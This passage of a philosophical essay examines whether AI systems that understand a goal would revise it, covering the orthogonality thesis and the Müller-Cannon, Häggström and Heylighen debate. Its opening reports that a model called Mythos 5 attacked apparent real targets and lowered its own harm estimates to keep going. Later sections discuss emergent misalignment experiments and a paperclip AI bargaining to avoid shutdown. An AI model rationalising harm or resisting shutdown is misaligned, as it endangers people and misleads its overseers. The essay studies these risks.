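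Another test is to confront the system with its own answer. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. A nurse reminded of the allergy would put down the syringe. The model stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7 per cent of cases, and in 56 per cent it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. In one exchange, it first put the chance that the target was real at 5 per cent, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. It had learned nothing new except that the higher figure was hard to reconcile with continuing, so in terms of the formula, it lowered p to protect its plan.

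Researchers could also reverse the incentive. In a harmless exercise that gives credit only for work on real systems, a model with motivated reasoning should start to mistake simulated systems for real ones. If it kept calling everything simulated, a fixed habit from training in simulations would explain this better.

A related experiment would give the model a fact that matters only if a person is real, such as their sleeping hours. If the model planned around those hours while describing the person as simulated, it would be applying its knowledge only where this helped the task.

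All these tests rely on what models say or do, but researchers would also like to examine their internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into text. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translated text contained signs that it was real. The tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the finding as weak. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by changing the activity, as others did when they altered the board represented inside an Othello network. They would strengthen whatever represents the target as a real person and let the model continue. If the model then stopped, it had been failing to use what it knew. If it made plans suited to a real person and attacked anyway, then knowing the target was real did not deter it.

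## Whether understanding a goal leads a system to revise it

Mythos 5 could state that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out. Some philosophers would expect a much more intelligent system to behave better. Such a system could evaluate whether its goal was worth pursuing, and might drop the goal if it concluded that it wasn't. Understanding would then lead to good conduct, but less directly than in claim (c), that a system which grasps what a person meant will act on it.

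The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a system to revise a goal just because it understands that goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine could therefore be highly intelligent and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

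The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system whose goal is to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, not how likely a sand-counting machine is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it modestly, as the claim that a system's intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

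### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis on this definition of intelligence, but they think people use it in an argument that needs a different one. They reconstruct the usual case for existential risk, here the risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
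3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Premise 1 is plausible if a superintelligence has general intelligence, far exceeding people in virtually every domain. Premise 2 is plausible if intelligence is purely instrumental, meaning only skill at finding ways to achieve goals. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, so Müller and Cannon try using each meaning throughout the argument.

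If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, premise 2 loses its support. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a machine that exceeded us in every domain should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them.

If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, premise 1 is hard to defend. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about anything beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. The researcher Stephen Omohundro imagines a chess machine that becomes a threat because it works out that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would improve its play. Müller and Cannon reply that this machine has gone beyond the frame of the game, meaning the set of things it treats as relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for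 good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that can widen its frame like the general already has much of what they call general intelligence.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In the disaster scenarios, this machine could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but apparently not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find it arbitrary to assume that it could have the first thought but not the second.

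Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals would reveal nothing. But then the extinction of humanity would be bad only by some people's standards, and those who warn of the risk have not defended this view. The other is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motive to act differently. They accept that this is possible, but they think it needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

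The example of the general supports the argument less than claimed. She reconsiders every battle, but always to win the war. Omohundro's chess machine likewise considers electricity because electricity affects its chess. In both cases, widening the frame adds new ways to reach the same goal, so neither example shows that a system that keeps widening its frame will eventually question its goal.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

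The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the usual argument by claiming that it requires only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he considers four possibilities that Müller and Cannon list: a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect on them but not inclined to, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones.

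He rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves the second open. Any planner has to reflect on its instrumental goals, but whether it would also reflect on its final goal may depend on its design.

His main argument concerns revision. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, the standard is still paperclips. It will switch only if

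E[paperclips | switch] > E[paperclips | keep],

where E stands for the expected number. If it expects 10¹⁸ paperclips from keeping its goal and a million from switching, it keeps the goal. However clever the machine is, a better estimate of these numbers is all that its intelligence adds to the comparison.

The same rule sometimes favours changing goals. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser expects almost no paperclips to exist if it refuses, so it rewrites its own goal.

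Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a less dramatic case. A machine that wants to make paperclips promises to look after its programmers so that they won't turn it off. They have no reason to believe the promise, because the machine would break it once it no longer feared them. The machine therefore changes its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, so that it really does want to keep its promise, and lets them inspect the change. It can still make more paperclips with half its effort than it could if it were switched off.

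Miller and colleagues conclude that intelligence and goals are not independent in every environment, since a more intelligent machine is more likely to see the advantage of changing its goal in exchange for better treatment. But the machine gains from the change only if others can observe its goal and it cares how they will treat it. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent around would have no such reason to change. Bargaining could therefore make a machine safer while people still had power over it, but this differs from a machine discovering that its original goal, such as making paperclips, doesn't matter.

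The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise by some more fundamental standard that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and the standard of worth would have been part of that goal from the beginning.

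### Considering a thought and accepting it

Müller and Cannon's question about the Go machine depends on what makes a thought "accessible". Häggström distinguishes being able to consider whether a proposition is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, including whether winning at Go matters. But the more intelligent a system is, the less likely it is to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

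Whether the machine will accept a moral statement depends on what the statement means. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine will reject the claim that keeping promises is better in itself. If "better" has a meaning unrelated to Go, the machine may well accept the claim, but accepting it need not affect its plans.

| Thought | Can the machine consider it? | Will it accept it? | Will it change its plans? |
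|---|---|---|---|
| A bribe would make my opponent lose | yes | if the evidence supports it | yes |
| Killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over pain | yes | if the evidence supports it | only if this affects its wins |
| Killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments | yes | yes | only if this affects its wins |
| The moon is made of green cheese | yes | no | no |

This answers the charge of arbitrariness. The machine can have all these thoughts, and it acts on the ones that bear on winning. Its belief about suffering doesn't contradict its goal of winning, so it also lacks the kind of incoherence that Loosemore thought a superintelligence would notice and repair.

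Häggström goes further and suggests that people may be ready to change their goals because they are confused about what they want. This is harder to accept, because he offers little evidence for it and it assumes that a machine normally has one clear goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) objects that the usual view of fixed goals rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. A system with many preferences and no settled way of ranking them has no single standard by which to reject a change, so Häggström's argument about revision doesn't apply to it.

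### If moral truths could motivate a machine

Häggström concedes that his argument would fail if three claims were all true. Moral realism is the claim that there are objective moral truths. Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term, is the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and moral internalism is the claim that an agent who knows them must act on them. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser will probably abandon its goal. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors was partly circular, because it assumed that a final goal like maximising paperclips can survive in a superintelligent mind, which the Tall Order denies.

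Some people find the Tall Order plausible. The forum essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that something far smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. After considering objections, its author gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two premises were independent, about 27 per cent would accept both. The true figure is probably lower, because realists, Dung thinks, are more likely than others to reject internalism.

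His main objection is that internalism doesn't have the consequence people want from it. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and feel no inclination to avoid it. Strict internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, since genuine ones motivate. Likewise, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

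A realist can reply that this machine fails to understand something that people understand, so it isn't superior to us in every domain. That may be a good reason not to call it "superintelligent", but it wouldn't make the machine less dangerous. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence allows for such a machine. He argues that even if a fully rational agent would grasp moral facts and act on them, a machine might lack the faculty this requires and still be superb at planning.

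The Tall Order might not save us either. Suppose the objective moral truth is that we should maximise pleasure. Bostrom has pointed out that human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a moral superintelligence might convert us into something that feels more of it per kilogram. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise notes that an AI which was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. He therefore thinks it reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of catastrophe, which he puts at very roughly 10 per cent over the next century.

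### Intelligence that begins with values

Dung reasonably holds that anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis must show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Heylighen (2026) tries to show something close to this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*.

In living things, he argues, knowledge and values evolved together. An animal that spits out bitter berries can avoid being poisoned. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection, which would otherwise weed out the animals that ate poison. Values also determine what is relevant to an organism, so an animal's eyes pick out food, mates and danger rather than giving it a neutral description of the world.

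Heylighen thinks any intelligent system needs this help because it can't examine every possible future. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Language models avoid the search by going straight to plausible continuations, and what is plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote the training text. Heylighen says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will suggest human flesh as a raw material.

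Intelligence needs a sense of relevance, but this sense need not come from a rich set of human values. KataGo uses a neural network to select which moves deserve attention, and the network learned this from games the program played against itself, not from human writing. Dung argues more generally that engineers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward they can specify, as long as the reward isn't too rare for the system to learn from. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever.

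Heylighen could answer that games are closed worlds, and that a single criterion would be useless in an open world of people, weather and markets. Nobody has built a system that learned to act capably in the open world from one narrow reward, and Dung accepts that it may be impossible. But Heylighen's argument that it is impossible is too strong. He says an AI could never eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, because the list would include rust, termites, nesting birds and sunspots. People who build airports can't list every obstacle either, but they deal with the likely ones and respond to the rest as they come up, which is all a dangerous planner would have to do.

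His account of language models is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He says they have no inherent values, only preferences acquired from text and human feedback. Different text and feedback should then produce different preferences, which is roughly what we would expect under the orthogonality thesis.

Experiments support this. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes models trained to give less weight to particular values. Ten such versions of Qwen3 8B averaged 71.6 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 73.0 per cent for the original, and 87.2 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 88.6 per cent.

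Training on a narrow task can also make a model's behaviour worse on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. After researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also suggested violence as a quick way to make money. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained each of eight models on 13 datasets that can produce the effect, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and hostility to humans, on subjects outside the training data. They also measured the models' capability, so as not to mistake a loss of ability for bad behaviour. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly misbehaved, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour.

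The way bad behaviour spreads from code to advice about money fits part of Heylighen's picture. A model's values seem to be connected to one another and to its knowledge, rather than stored in a separate goal component. But the models trained to give less weight to particular values kept nearly all their ability. These models had already learned from human writing, so the experiment shows that a system can keep its abilities while its values change. It doesn't show that the system could have acquired those abilities without any values.

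Mythos 5 counts more directly against the claim that learned values filter out harmful steps. It was trained on the same sort of human writing as other models and still attacked outsiders in most of AISI's simulated scenarios. Models first learn to predict text, but later stages of training reward them for completing tasks. Heylighen accepts that a model might take unethical steps to help a user, such as blackmailing the user's boss, and recommends training it not to. This is sensible, but it means developers have to add or protect the good values.

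*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) also uses evidence from language models to challenge the orthogonality thesis, arguing that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense. But common sense is not a final goal. If broad training reliably produces it, that supports claim (b), that an accurate model of the world includes what people mean, but does not establish what the system will do with that knowledge.

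### Where reflection would come from

Part of what people call reflecting on goals is simply competent planning. Any good planner has to drop sub-goals that no longer serve their purpose and resolve conflicts between its goals. Müller and Cannon describe an adult playing chess with a small child, who realises that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and lets the child win. The adult cared about the child all along and was weighing that against winning, not giving up a goal. A machine whose only goal was winning would have nothing to weigh against it.

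*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats judging whether a goal is worth pursuing as a separate ability from intelligence: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." On this view, designers have to decide whether to include that ability, and they may have ordinary reasons to do so. The forum essay *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* gives the example of an AI that writes advertisements and has to check that they are honest. The check is useful only if it can overrule the AI's main goal. An AI with such a check might still not ask whether it should be writing advertisements at all.

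Designers who wanted a system to question its goal would have to supply a standard for judging it, and they could get that standard wrong, just as they could the original goal. A system that can reason its way out of making paperclips might also reason its way out of caring about people. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order implies that it would always settle in the same place. If there are a modest number of stable goals, designers don't have to get the initial goal exactly right, but it has to be close enough to a good stable goal for the system's own reflection to lead there.
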